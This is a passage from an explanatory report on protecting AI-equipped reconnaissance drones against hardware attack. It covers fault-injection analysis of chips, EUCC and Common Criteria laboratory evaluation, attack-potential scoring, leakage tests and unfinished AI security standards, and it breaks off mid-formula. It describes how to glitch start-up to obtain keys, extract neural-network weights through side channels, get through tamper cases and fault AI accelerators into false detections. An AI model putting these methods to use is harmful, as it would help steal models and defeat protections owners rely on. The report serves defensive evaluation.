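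**Replaceable cryptography.** Nvidia's example configuration for the Orin burns in a key for RSA, a signature method that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. To keep one broken method or stolen key from compromising the whole fleet, designers who expect a drone to serve for decades should check which other methods the boot ROM supports and whether they can switch to a spare key. The drone also needs to reject outdated software, because an attacker may reinstall an old version that is properly signed but has a known flaw.

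### Testing a chip before it exists

Chip designers can use pre-silicon analysis to look for some of these weaknesses before manufacture. *SYNFI* (2022) introduces a tool that extracts the sensitive part of a chip's netlist, simulates faults in it, and then uses formal verification to determine what each fault could do.

*SYNFI* describes a test of its tool on OpenTitan, an open-source design for a small security chip that can serve as a root of trust. The researchers found serious weaknesses in the design's unprotected encryption circuit, designed countermeasures, checked them with the same tool and gave them to the project. Fixing such a flaw in a finished chip is usually not feasible because the factory would have to produce a new version.

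CEA-List's *Analyzing robustness of secure systems against fault injection attacks* describes the French research institute's later work on the same chip with Graz University of Technology. Their tool, µArchiFI, combines the circuit, the program that runs on it and a description of the attacker's goal. It could originally handle only about a hundred instructions, but a new method extended the analysis to the 2,500 instructions in the first stage of OpenTitan's start-up code.

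The analysis revealed one previously unknown weakness, which an attacker could not have exploited in that start-up code. The team proved that a patch removed it. They also proved that the secure processor withstands any single fault of the kind they modelled. Attacks that use several faults are much harder to rule out. The processor's circuit is about as large as 130,000 simple logic gates, so two simultaneous faults could affect any of more than eight billion pairs of gates, even before allowing for the different moments in the program when they could occur.

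*Using digital twins to consolidate future embedded systems* (CEA, 2025) describes a more ambitious project, TwinSec, which started in late 2024 and is still at the research stage. Its researchers want to build a digital twin, a virtual model of a component's hardware and software, and attack it with a simulated laser. Designers could then check whether a countermeasure works before anyone makes the chip. TwinSec and a related project, Forward, will compare predictions from simulation with laboratory measurements and extend the analysis to multiple faults and more complex processors.

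The comparison with measurements matters because simulated faults can differ from real ones, as they did for Gaine and colleagues. Even a perfect proof would cover only the faults in its model, and it would do little for a drone maker who buys a finished module without access to the netlist. That buyer can ask the chipmaker for the results, or buy a development board and try to glitch it before ordering 300 modules.

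### Is early assessment cheaper?

Engineers often say that fixing a mistake costs ten times more at each later stage of development. Albin, in *The Cost of SoC Bugs*, looked for the origin of this rule while working on chip design at Oracle. He found no public studies supporting the ratio for hardware. The charts he traced went back to software projects of the 1970s, when programmers still used punch cards. He still thought the general trend resembled what happens on real chip projects.

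The evidence that software defects take more effort to fix later is mixed. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that later fixes did not consistently take more effort. All the projects used the same disciplined development method, so the result may not apply elsewhere, and two of the researchers worked for an organisation that promotes the method. The paper also reviews older estimates, which vary widely. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM reported that fixes after delivery cost more than a hundred times as much as early ones on large projects. At one NASA centre, certain minor defects took 1.2 hours to fix early and 1.5 hours late.

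Software results are a poor guide to hardware because fixing a hardware flaw can require manufacturing the chip again. *The Quest to Build Trust Earlier in Digital Design* (2024) argues that finding errors early in chip design makes changes cheaper. Semiconductor Engineering's *Secure at First Silicon* argues that designers often discover side-channel leakage only when a laboratory measures the first chips. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither source includes a measured comparison.

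The most useful figures come from GAO's 2004 report on American weapons. GAO staff interviewed officials from 17 programmes and studied six in depth. Protection against tampering added an estimated $31 million, or 10%, to the cost of one programme's units. Another programme needed an extra $56 million, also 10%. A third awarded a $12.5 million contract for protection, which contributed to a six-month delay.

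Some problems clearly resulted from poor timing. In one programme, the team applying a protective coating did not coordinate with the other teams, and nobody discovered that the coating caused malfunctions until just before production. In another programme, the coating also caused malfunctions, and a national laboratory melted key components while trying to solve the problem.

GAO concluded that protection generally becomes harder and more expensive the later a programme adds it. Its figures show the cost of protection but do not compare early and late protection on similar systems, and the Department of Defense had not systematically collected such costs. GAO closed its recommendation on early planning as implemented because of a policy the department issued in 2008, but GAO's follow-up report that year found that managers still lacked models for estimating the cost of protection. In 2020,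 Breaking Defense's *Major DOD Acquisition Programs Flounder on Cybersecurity* reported that GAO had consistently found that adding cybersecurity late costs more money and time, but the article gave no ratio of late to early costs.

There is therefore little measured evidence of how much early assessment saves. The stronger reason to assess early is that some changes, such as correcting a boot ROM, are impossible once a drone is in service.

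### The case for protecting later, or less

Strong hardware protection can cost more than it saves on a cheap drone that flies once. In one of GAO's cases, the contractor estimated a recurring price of $3,372 per unit for tamper protection. At that price, protecting 300 drones would cost about $1 million, and the protection may cost more than a small one-way drone itself. The drone's neural network may also be out of date before an opponent finishes extracting it.

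Assessment also takes time. One programme office in GAO's report spent months agreeing on a list of critical technologies with its contractor. A drone maker with a product cycle of a few months cannot wait that long, and armed forces are under pressure to buy faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) recommends that the Department of Defense structure newer programmes for speed.

Opponents also have easier options than attacking a chip. Campus Cyber's two worked examples of harm to a drone's imaging are false or jammed sensor signals and sensors that stop working. An opponent who can jam satellite navigation has little reason to glitch a processor to spoil one flight. This is a good reason to deal with jamming first, but jamming does not give the opponent a copy of the model.

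Buyers of commercial modules cannot change the chip's internal circuits, which limits what a threat model can achieve, but they can choose between modules and switch on the security features these include. Nvidia lists secure boot, disk encryption and memory encryption among the features of its Jetson platform. The modules in the Russian Molniya drone were reportedly unencrypted, and its makers could probably have protected its target list by using features like these.

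Some protection can be added at the end of development. IO+'s *Protecting Europe’s drones from being captured, cracked or copied* (2026) reports on Emproof, a company that changes compiled programs, without needing the source code, so that they behave as before but are harder to analyse. Emproof says its customers already use the method in car braking systems. The method could slow down an opponent who has copied a drone's software. Emproof says it can also protect AI models, but changing the program does not by itself hide the weights from an electromagnetic probe.

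The company puts the overhead at 10% to 20%, mostly in memory. If a drone's software already fills 90% of the available memory, a 10% increase just fits, but a 20% increase does not. The defence by Kurian and colleagues is also added late and needs spare capacity, so both methods are easier to add if the designers left room at the start.

Starting early is right for an AI assistant for fighter pilots, an unattended sensor or a vehicle that will spend decades passing through depots. Attackers have time and repeated access to such equipment, and replacing its chips is expensive. The critics are right that elaborate protection is wasteful for one-way drones that last a few weeks, but it is still worth spending a day to choose a module with secure boot, encrypt the storage and close the debug port.

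The 300 reconnaissance drones fall between these cases. Before ordering parts, their designers should choose the processor, decide how to handle keys and set the spare capacity, because two years is long enough for an opponent to exploit a mistake. They can leave program hardening until the software is finished, and add protection against side-channel attacks only if the weights prove valuable enough to justify slower recognition.

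## How does an accredited laboratory evaluate a device?

The designers of the 300 reconnaissance drones can test whether the drones meet their requirements, but the army that buys them would have to trust the designers' results. An independent laboratory can check the designers' claims by attacking the drone. In the European Union, the main scheme for this is the EUCC, a voluntary certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, the international standard for security evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which sets out the scheme, does not let manufacturers assess their own products.

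### Who checks whom

A developer who wants a certificate gives the product and its documentation to an ITSEF (Information Technology Security Evaluation Facility, called a CESTI in France), a laboratory approved to test products under a certification scheme. The laboratory tests the product and reports its findings to a certification body, which reviews the report and decides whether to issue the certificate. A national accreditation body checks that the laboratory and the certification body are competent. A national cybersecurity authority supervises the scheme and decides which laboratories may do the most demanding work.

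In France, the cybersecurity authority, ANSSI, runs the national certification centre, which the accreditation body, Cofrac, accredits (Cofrac, *Attestation N° 5-0669*). ANSSI issued the first two EUCC certificates in April 2025, according to *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA publishes the technical rules for the EUCC scheme.

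European Accreditation, the association of accreditation bodies, explains that its members assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025 and certification bodies against ISO/IEC 17065. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories of all kinds and covers matters such as trained staff, suitable equipment, sound methods and impartiality. Accreditation confirms a laboratory's competence only for the activities listed on its certificate.

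Cofrac's *Attestation d'accréditation* (2026) lists these activities for the laboratory at CEA-Leti, CEA's microelectronics institute in Grenoble. The laboratory's evaluators may review design documents at the most demanding Common Criteria level, sample source code and inspect the sites where a product is developed. For vulnerability analysis, however, the certificate lists only AVA_VAN.2, the second of five levels in the Common Criteria. Higher AVA_VAN levels require deeper analysis and resistance to stronger attackers. The EUCC classes levels 1 and 2 as "substantial" assurance and levels 3 to 5 as "high".

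To evaluate products at the "high" levels, a laboratory also needs authorisation from the national cybersecurity authority. The authority interviews the evaluators and reviews at least one pilot evaluation to confirm that they can test a product against skilled, well-equipped attackers. For example, evaluators have to read a microcontroller's source code and write their own attack software, according to ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements*. The authorisation names the product categories it covers and cannot outlast the accreditation.

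Cofrac therefore vouches for a laboratory's general competence and ANSSI for its ability to imitate strong attackers, but neither vouches for any product the laboratory has tested. An authorisation in one field is also weak evidence of competence in another. Thales and CEA announced in a November 2025 press release that CEA's laboratory was the first in France with ANSSI's approval to carry out EUCC evaluations of products containing post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Thales's own laboratory was expected to follow. Approval to evaluate this cryptography does not prove that a laboratory is skilled at testing neural networks.

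The switch to the EUCC is recent. National Common Criteria schemes stopped taking new products in February 2025, and laboratories had until 27 February 2026 to finish the evaluations already under way. European Accreditation found that accreditation bodies still needed to agree on how to define a laboratory's scope, and arranged a workshop on this for April 2026. Until they agree, certificates from two countries may be hard to compare. CEA-Leti's own certificate was valid only from 12 March to 30 September 2026, and Cofrac advises customers to check the current version online.

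### A laboratory in the same group as the manufacturer

Thales makes defence equipment and owns an evaluation laboratory in Toulouse. According to Thales' *stringent security testing for electronic components we can all trust*, the laboratory injects faults with lasers, measures side channels and searches components for backdoors. It also offers to help customers fix the problems it finds and get their products certified.

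This creates two conflicts of interest, because evaluators might have to judge a product from another part of their own group or a repair that their colleagues proposed. The EU's Cybersecurity Act requires laboratories to be independent of the products they assess and forbids consultancy that would compromise their judgement. The certification body also reviews every report. A body that issues "high" certificates undergoes a peer assessment at least every five years. This assessment includes the laboratory when it covers a specialised field such as smartcards.

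A reviewer checking the report can see whether the evaluators scored an attack sensibly, but will find it much harder to notice an attack that nobody tried. So if Thales built the reconnaissance drone, the army would do better to insist on a laboratory outside the Thales group, such as CEA-Leti's. CEA is a public research body, though it works with Thales on joint projects.

A competitor of Thales has the opposite problem, because it may have to show its source code to a rival's laboratory during an evaluation. The Commission requires laboratories to protect business secrets, but the competitor may still prefer to use another laboratory.

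### From the security target to the bench

An evaluation starts with the security target, the developer's statement of what the product protects, against which threats and under which assumptions. This document also defines the target of evaluation, which is the exact product or part of a product that the laboratory tests. For the drone, this could be the whole aircraft, the computer module that runs the neural network, or just the module's start-up and key storage.

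The developer may advertise the certification only for that scope, and the certification body must state whether the certification covers the whole product. An army buying a certified drone should therefore read the scope first, because a camera or flight controller outside it may never have been tested against attacks.

For some products, the developer can adopt a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a product category. The Commission recommends profiles for products such as passports, payment terminals and tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. The drone's developer would probably have to write a target from scratch. The threat model from the design stage supplies most of the information required for it.

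The evaluators first check that the target is complete and consistent. They then compare it with the design documents, the manuals and, at higher levels, the source code. This comparison can be tedious, but it saves time later. For example, if a manual describes a service mode that reopens the drone's debug port, the evaluators know where to start. They also examine how the developer builds and delivers the product, since protection on the drone is of little use if anybody in the factory can copy the signing key.

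Next they test whether the security functions work as described, for instance whether the module refuses unsigned software. After these tests, they act as attackers. They collect known weaknesses of similar products, look for new ones in the design and try to exploit the most promising ones.

When a device has a protective case, the first obstacle for evaluators is often mechanical. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) describes softening glue with a hairdryer, dissolving epoxy resin with a solvent and pushing a needle between the wires of a tamper-detecting mesh. Once inside the case, the evaluators can measure or disturb the chip in the ways described earlier.

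Evaluators have limited time to test a device, whereas real attackers may have years. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) estimates that testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 takes about three person-months. A product built on an already certified chip takes between one and three person-months, because the evaluators can reuse the earlier results.

Developers can make up for some of the missing time by supplying samples with a known key, or "open samples", on which the evaluators can run their own software or switch off some protections. An evaluator who wants to glitch the drone's start-up could use an open sample to find the sensitive moment without triggering an alarm each time, and then attack the real module. To keep the result fair, the evaluator estimates the effort with and without this help, and normally the lower figure counts. Using such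 a sample adds points to the estimate, from 0 if anybody can get one to 9 if it never leaves a small team at the developer.

### What a leakage test shows

Before attempting a full side-channel attack, evaluators can test whether the chip's signals depend on its data at all. They can use the test that Kurian and colleagues applied to their defence, which compares traces from a fixed input with traces from random ones. For each moment in the traces, they calculate Welch's t-statistic:

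$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_F - \bar{x}_R}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_F^2}{n_F} + \dfrac{s_R^2}{n_R}}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_F$ and $\bar{x}_R$ are the average signals in the fixed and random groups, $s_F$ and $s_R$ are their standard deviations, and $n_F$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of traces. If the chip leaked nothing, $|t|$ would exceed 4.5 at a given moment only about seven times in a million, so evaluators treat a larger value as evidence of leakage. In a trace with a million moments, they should still expect about seven false alarms, so they usually repeat the test to see whether the peaks return.

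Suppose the two averages differ by 5% of the standard deviation. With 10,000 traces in each group, $t$ is about 3.5 and the chip passes. With 20,000 in each, $t$ is 5 and the same chip fails, so a pass is meaningful only together with the number of traces.

In *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA*, Waszkiewicz (2026) applied the test to the AES cipher on an FPGA, with 20,000 traces per configuration. The value exceeded 4.5 at 84 points in the power signal and at 10 points in the electromagnetic signal. The design therefore failed the criteria of ISO/IEC 17825, a standard for this kind of test.

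Those 84 points show when the signal depends on the data, but they do not contain the key. Some leakage may come from the chip loading its input, which an attacker often knows. Where a point depends on the key, an attacker still needs a model that links the signal to particular key bits, and enough traces to tell the candidates apart. One strong point can reveal more about the key than dozens of weak ones, so the larger count for power doesn't make the power attack eight times easier.

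Passing a leakage assessment doesn't guarantee that a device is secure either, because an attacker might record more traces or combine several moments that each look harmless. Under ENISA's smartcard rules, a leakage assessment is therefore preparation. Evaluators use it to estimate how many traces an attack would need, then test the real product with a suitable attack. A chip could fail ISO/IEC 17825 and still receive an EUCC certificate, as long as every successful attack takes enough effort.

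### Scoring an attack

Evaluators express that effort as attack potential, a score based on factors such as time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment. The EUCC has one scoring table for smartcards and similar chips and another for hardware devices with security boxes, meaning electronics in a protective case. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* confirms that the current versions of both tables became final with an amendment in December 2025.

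The second table fits a drone's computer better. Applus+ (2025), a testing company, argues that control units in cars are exposed to attack in much the same way as security boxes, and a drone's computer is more like those units than like a bank card.

With both tables, the evaluator scores an attack in two phases and adds the scores. In the identification phase, someone works out the attack and shows that it succeeds. In the exploitation phase, someone else repeats it on another device by following written instructions. The evaluator rates the whole attack path together, because scoring each step separately would count the same expert or oscilloscope several times.

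One example is an opponent who glitches a captured drone's start-up to obtain its storage key. The scores below are illustrative, since no laboratory has measured this drone.

| Factor | Working out the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks of work | 3 | One day | 2 |
| Expertise | Expert | 2 | Proficient | 1 |
| Knowledge | Public documents | 0 | Public documents | 0 |
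| Samples | One bought module, one captured drone | 5 | One captured drone | 4 |
| Equipment | Digital oscilloscope (specialised) | 3 | Cheap glitching tool (standard) | 2 |
| Risk of discovery | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Total | | 13 | | 9 |

The bought module scores only 1 point because it lacks the drone's own software, while a working drone scores 4. An opponent who already has the drone can work on it without interruption, so the last factor adds no points and the total is 22.

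The easiest successful attack determines the product's rating. In the next table, the smartcard thresholds come from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, and the security box thresholds come from ENISA.

| Score on the security-box table | Score on the smartcard table | The product resists attackers with | Highest AVA_VAN level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–13.5 | 0–15 | No rating | None |
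| 14–15.5 | 16–20 | Basic potential | 2 |
| 16–24.5 | 21–24 | Enhanced-basic potential | 3 |
| 25–34.5 | 25–30 | Moderate potential | 4 |
| 35 or more | 31 or more | High potential | 5 |

With 22 points, the drone's computer could reach AVA_VAN.3 if no easier attack exists. The EUCC labels this level "high" assurance. A buyer could easily misread this label, because the product would resist only attackers with enhanced-basic potential, and an intelligence service with a captured drone is surely a stronger opponent.

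The score also depends on what the drones share. Under ENISA's smartcard rules, an attack normally earns no exploitation points if carrying it out once reveals a master key that all devices share, since nobody has to repeat it. This rule would remove 9 points from the drone's score and leave 13, which is too low for any rating. Giving each drone its own key restores the 9 points for an attack on the key, but not for an attack on the neural network, which is the same in every drone. If the asset is the network's weights, an evaluator could reasonably give the attack only 13 points.

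Even a very long attack scores few points for time. On the security-box table, working out an attack scores 5 points if it takes more than a month, however much longer it takes. A month means 180 hours of work, and evaluators divide the hours a machine runs unattended by three. The ten days (240 hours) of recording for the attack on the Jetson Nano would therefore count as 80 hours and score 3 points. The extraction that would take ten months of measurements would score 5.

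### The certificate and what follows

The laboratory sets out its tests, scores and reasoning in an evaluation technical report. The developer can dispute a score before certification, and if the laboratory and developer cannot agree, the certification body decides. This is sensible, but a result just above a threshold may partly reflect negotiation. An army should therefore be more cautious about a product that scores 25 than about one that scores 34, even though both get the same rating.

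At AVA_VAN.4 and 5, the EUCC is largely limited to smartcards, security boxes and products with a specially listed protection profile. Other products need an exception from the national authority. A certificate normally lasts at most five years, and the developer promises that every unit sold under it is identical to the one the laboratory tested.

The developer then has to watch for new weaknesses and work out whether an attacker of the certified strength could exploit them. If one could, and the weakness can't be repaired, the certification body withdraws the certificate. A flaw like the one in the Tegra X2's boot ROM could therefore end a certificate while drones containing the chip remain in service. National authorities also check at least 4% of the valid certificates in their country each year.

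Changes to the product are a greater difficulty for AI. In the January 2025 version of the EUCC, a minor change needs only a short maintenance report, but a major one requires a new evaluation. An army that replaces its neural network every month could not wait for an evaluation each time. If the network lies outside the target of evaluation and the laboratory has approved the update mechanism, the developer can install a new network and report it within five working days. This gives developers a strong incentive to leave the network out and certify only the computer around it.

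*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) revised the rules for reassessing a certified product when the threat has changed but the product has not. Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, reproduces the Commission's explanation. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

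### France's time-limited alternative

A full Common Criteria evaluation may take longer than a small drone maker keeps its product on sale. France offers a shorter evaluation, the CSPN (*certification de sécurité de premier niveau*, or first-level security certification). The laboratory works for a limited time, reads as few documents as possible and spends most of its effort attacking the product.

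ANSSI's *Critères pour l'évaluation en vue d'une certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2024) divides the work into five phases. The evaluators check the security target, install the product, study its documentation, test its security functions and finally attack it. They try the easiest attacks first and change their plan as they learn more. For example, if they find a way to run their own code on the drone, they can drop a less promising test to find out what else that lets them do. They may also fail a product just for having more known vulnerabilities than they can analyse in the time available. This pressures developers to update old software before they apply.

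The CSPN has its own scoring table, and a product fails if any successful attack scores 13 or less. If an attack needs physical intervention and equipment, the evaluators instead score it on whichever of the two hardware tables suits the product better.

The choice of table can decide whether a device passes. The drone would pass on the security-box table, where the attack scores 22 points. On the smartcard table, under the same assumptions, the attack scores 11 points for identification and 7 for exploitation. The total of 18 is lower mainly because that table gives no points for obtaining fewer than ten samples. A product with this score resists only basic attackers. The CSPN requires resistance to enhanced-basic attackers, so the drone would fail. ANSSI asks laboratories to consult its certification centre when they are unsure which table to use.

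ANSSI also warns that no evaluation can guarantee the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities. This is true of a three-month evaluation too, but a shorter one leaves more attacks untried. A CSPN would suit the first version of the reconnaissance drone, because it could find an open debug port or a weak start-up process while the product is still in use. A pilot's assistant that will serve for decades justifies the slower evaluation.

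### When expertise becomes cheap

The scoring tables are based on the assumption that skilled attackers are scarce. ENISA distinguishes experts, who can invent attacks or adapt them to a new target, from proficient attackers, who can only follow detailed instructions. An AI model that could adapt a published attack to an unfamiliar chip would remove much of that distinction.

In 2025, the two French laboratories, Thales and CEA, studied how well implementations of HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, resisted side-channel attacks. They had no earlier analysis to follow, and they found previously unpublished vulnerabilities. ENISA would call this kind of work expert. If an AI model could do the same work for anyone who paid, an attacker would no longer need an expert.

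The scoring rules don't handle AI well. Suppose a model worked out an attack in 60 hours, at a cost of $100,000. If an evaluator treated the 60 hours as unattended machine time, the security-box rules would divide them by three, because a computer can work 24 hours a day and a person only 8. The resulting 20 hours would score 2 points. This calculation does not account for a hundred AI agents working in parallel. ENISA's smartcard rules count online services as equipment and class purchases between €10,000 and €200,000 as specialised, so $100,000 of AI use would probably score 3 points. If the attacker already needed a specialised oscilloscope, the AI would add few if any points, because normally only the highest equipment rating counts.

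AI's effect on the drone's rating depends on which table is used. Suppose AI lets a proficient attacker work out the glitch in one week, when it would otherwise take an expert three. On the security-box table, the total falls from 22 to 20 and the rating stays the same. On the smartcard table, it falls from 18 to 14 and the product loses its rating. The smartcard table gives 5 points for identification by an expert and 2 for identification by a proficient attacker, while the security-box table separates them by only one point. More than half of the drone's 22 points come from samples and equipment, which a language model cannot supply.

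Glitching a chip still takes physical trials, some of which destroy the sample. AI should help most with the parts of a hardware attack that are done on a computer, such as analysing traces, reading firmware and writing the software that controls the equipment.

If AI does make expertise easier to obtain, old scores that depend mainly on expertise will be too high, and smartcards and secure chips often have such scores. ENISA's rules already account for some of the ways attacks get easier over time. Once an attack is established, the time and skill that went into inventing it no longer count, and ENISA expects to revise its equipment lists as tools get cheaper. But a certificate issued in 2026 can remain valid until 2031, and its holder has little reason to ask for a stricter score in the meantime. Certification bodies could start with the products that cleared a threshold by only two or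 three points, since lowering the required expertise by one level is enough to change their rating.

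## Can existing evaluation criteria handle a neural network?

The simplest way to certify the drone's computer is to leave the neural network out of the target of evaluation. If an army wants the network included, evaluators must apply the Common Criteria to something quite unlike a smartcard. The Common Criteria method works best on a product with a clear boundary, functions that a designer can write down, pass-or-fail tests, a fixed version, and secrets about as short as a cryptographic key. A neural network poses problems on every one of these points, though some are manageable.

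### Drawing the boundary

In March 2025 the Swedish firewall maker Clavister announced that its "AI-powered" software had received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+, a fairly demanding package of requirements. Three months later, Clavister (2025) clarified that the security target did not include the AI functions. The certificate was genuine, but customers who had read only the first announcement could easily have believed that a laboratory had tested the AI by attacking it.

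A developer who wants to include the AI still has to decide what belongs to it. The drone's network is a file of weights, but the drone's reports also depend on the compiler that converts the file for the chip, the program that resizes the camera image and the confidence threshold above which a detection counts. If somebody raises that threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the drone stops reporting a truck it recognises with 84% confidence, even though no weight has changed. The training images also matter, although they were never on the device.

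The international working group that maintains the Common Criteria, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, is studying whether to redefine the term "target of evaluation". The present concept assumes an IT product on the customer's own premises. The group's *Liaison Statement to CCUF* (2026) lists AI among the cases that may not fit this concept, along with cloud services and processors supplied as design code. In March the group extended the study by six months.

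### Functions that nobody can fully specify

An evaluator can check a function such as "the module refuses unsigned software" against the design, the source code and the module's behaviour. "The network recognises trucks" can't be checked against the source code in the same way, because no line of code defines a truck. The network learned what counts as a truck from its training images, so gaps in those images, such as a lack of trucks under camouflage nets, also affect what it recognises.

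The developer can instead specify a measurable requirement, such as that the network finds at least 99% of the trucks in a random sample of 3,000 pictures. If it misses none, the true miss rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to pictures like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover a truck that an opponent has repainted to fool the network. Civil aviation's approach, learning assurance, adds evidence about the training data and process.

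Evaluators also have to search public sources for known weaknesses, which is hard in a field with so many publications. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959*, a proposal for a new standard on the British Standards Institution's site, counts about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. At fifteen minutes per paper, reading those on adversarial attacks would take one evaluator nearly four months, longer than ENISA expects a laboratory to spend testing a new chip.

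### Partial failures and monthly versions

An attack on secure boot has a clear outcome, because the unsigned software either runs or doesn't. Evaluators have long handled attacks that rarely succeed by scoring the effort they require. But an attack on a neural network can do varying degrees of damage. The laser attack that cut a digit classifier's accuracy from 92% to 39% clearly succeeded, but evaluators could disagree about whether a fault that cuts it to 90% counts as a success.

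Average accuracy can also hide a complete failure on one type of object. If 40 of 1,000 test images show trucks, a network that misses every truck and gets everything else right scores 96%, even though it is useless to an army watching a road for trucks.

ICMC's *From Glitches to Leaks* (2026), the abstract of a talk at a conference on cryptographic modules, describes faults that made a commercial AI accelerator report objects that weren't there and miss real ones, with high confidence, while the device kept running normally. A laboratory that counts only crashes and error messages would have missed these failures. The researchers used the chip's electromagnetic emissions to tell which stage of the calculation it had reached, and timed their faults accordingly. The abstract gives no success rates, so it is better evidence that such failures occur than that an attacker can cause them reliably.

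Certifying each new version may be harder. An army that retrains its network every month would produce 60 versions during a five-year certificate. With ordinary software, a developer can often show that a change to the map display doesn't affect the signature check, so the evaluators can limit their work to the changed part. But retraining a network on a new type of truck adjusts weights that also help it recognise cars. If the developer froze most layers and retrained only the last one, an evaluator could confirm that most of the weights were the same, but the network's answers could still change for any image.

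### A secret with millions of numbers

An AES-256 key has 256 bits. An attacker who is missing eight of them can find the key by trying all 256 possible combinations, but if a hundred are missing, there are far too many combinations to try and the recovered bits are useless. An evaluator can therefore usually decide whether an attack has exposed the key.

The share of correct bits in a stolen model is a poor measure of what the thief has gained, because the effect of an error depends on which bit is wrong. A network with 1.7 million weights of 8 bits each contains 13.6 million bits. If the thief gets the lowest bit of every weight wrong, the copy has 1.7 million errors, but each weight is off by only 1 on a scale from −128 to 127, and the copy will probably work almost as well as the original. In the top bits, a handful of errors can ruin a small classifier.

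Whether a theft succeeds depends on what the attacker wants. Coqueret and colleagues extracted an imperfect copy of an image classifier, which a commercial rival might not bother to sell. But most of the adversarial examples built on the copy also fooled the original, so it would be very useful to an opponent who wants to hide trucks. A security target that only lists "the weights" as a secret doesn't define what counts as a successful theft.

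### The 2026 edition and two unfinished standards

The fifth edition of ISO/IEC 15408, the standard behind the Common Criteria, was published in May 2026 and does almost nothing about these problems. For Part 1, which sets out the general model, ISO (2026) lists the main changes as updated terminology, revised rules for claiming conformity, a more accurate specification of modular protection profiles, and corrections. For Part 3, which contains the assurance requirements, ISO (2026) lists changes to terminology and the addition of one developer task missing from the previous edition.

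Whether a laboratory uses lasers or probes depends on the threats in the security target, the product type and the AVA_VAN level, as the standard prescribes neither. A warning in Part 1 is relevant to neural networks: applying the criteria with unsuitable methods or to inappropriate products "can result in meaningless evaluation results".

Two projects aim to supply suitable methods. The first, ISO/IEC 26160, is at an early stage. It began on 3 February 2026, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 26160*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN. ISO describes it as notes on applying the existing assurance requirements and evaluation steps to AI, and it may add a class of security functions specific to AI.

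ISO/IEC 25959 would give image recognition its own attack potential table, as smartcards already have. The document had reached a second working draft by June 2026, according to ISO. The proposal on BSI's site argues that the general table contains nothing specific to deep learning. It suggests rating attacks by the number of queries, graphics processor time, the attacker's knowledge of the model and how visible the altered image is.

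Under the proposal, evaluators would also choose which attacks to consider according to the stakes. For a personal gadget, they would assume an attacker who knows little about the model. For an automatic supermarket till, they would concentrate on attacks that work on physical objects, such as a sticker that makes an expensive drink pass for a cheap one. For a self-driving car, they would assume an attacker who knows the weights, the training data and the defences. This assumption suits a drone that opponents will capture, although they are unlikely to find the training data on board.

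The proposal covers altered inputs, poisoned training data and attacks on privacy, but mentions no attack on the chip. Its measures are also untried. *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), an abstract from the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC), reports that the editors are still developing attack scenarios and may later set up a project to test the measures on a model target. Until the measures are tested, it is unclear whether two laboratories would give the same attack the same score.

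### What the French laboratories propose

In 2025 ANSSI set up a working group with the French ITSEFs and other organisations to develop ways of evaluating products that contain an AI model. It presented the results at the same conference in Rome on 1 October 2026. The ICCC (2026) programme lists Julie Chuzel of ANSSI and Renaud Squelard of Serma Safety & Security, a French company, as the speakers.

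According to the talk's abstract, *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (ICCC, 2026), the group based its approaches on the Common Criteria, with some extensions. The approaches are generic, targeting no particular use or evaluation level, and the group wants international approval for them. One method could then serve the reconnaissance drone, a pilot's assistant and a door camera. But a generic method cannot settle how much lost accuracy counts as a successful attack, because the answer differs for each of these products. Each security target or protection profile would have to specify that threshold.

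It is unclear from the abstract whether the extensions include disturbing a chip while the network runs. The publications listed on ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page, with entries up to May 2026, include security guidance and joint international statements but no evaluation method. A laboratory outside the group therefore has an outline but no published procedure to follow.

### European AI standards and physical attacks

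The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted an AI standard, *prEN 18282*, that would support the cybersecurity requirements the EU's AI Act places on high-risk systems. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. The Act exempts purely military systems, so an army's use of the standard would be voluntary.

Under the draft, the provider of an AI system identifies the system's assets, vulnerabilities and threats, chooses measures and tests them. The draft has separate headings for poisoned training data, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in writing.

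None of the headings on testing mentions physical attacks, and the draft leaves the conventional security of the supporting infrastructure to other standards. A tester could interpret "confidentiality testing" to include the use of an electromagnetic probe, but nothing in the headings calls for one.

ETSI, another European standards organisation, finished earlier, publishing *EN 304 223* in December 2025. The standard sets minimum security requirements for a wide range of AI models and systems, so conformity with it doesn't show a buyer that anyone has tested the chip against laser attacks. ETSI's 2022 report on the role of hardware in AI security is a background document and sets no requirements that a laboratory could test.

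A Common Criteria certificate can exclude the AI, as Clavister's did, and prEN 18282 mostly doesn't cover hardware. An attack on the hardware that affects the AI may therefore not be evaluated under either. For example, if an electromagnetic pulse makes a drone report "no vehicle", the hardware evaluators and the AI evaluators could each reasonably regard the attack as the other's responsibility.

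### What a sound method would measure

A method that closed this gap would have to start with the success rate for a given effort. In one of the experiments by Hommes and colleagues, 13% of pulses produced the fault they wanted. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

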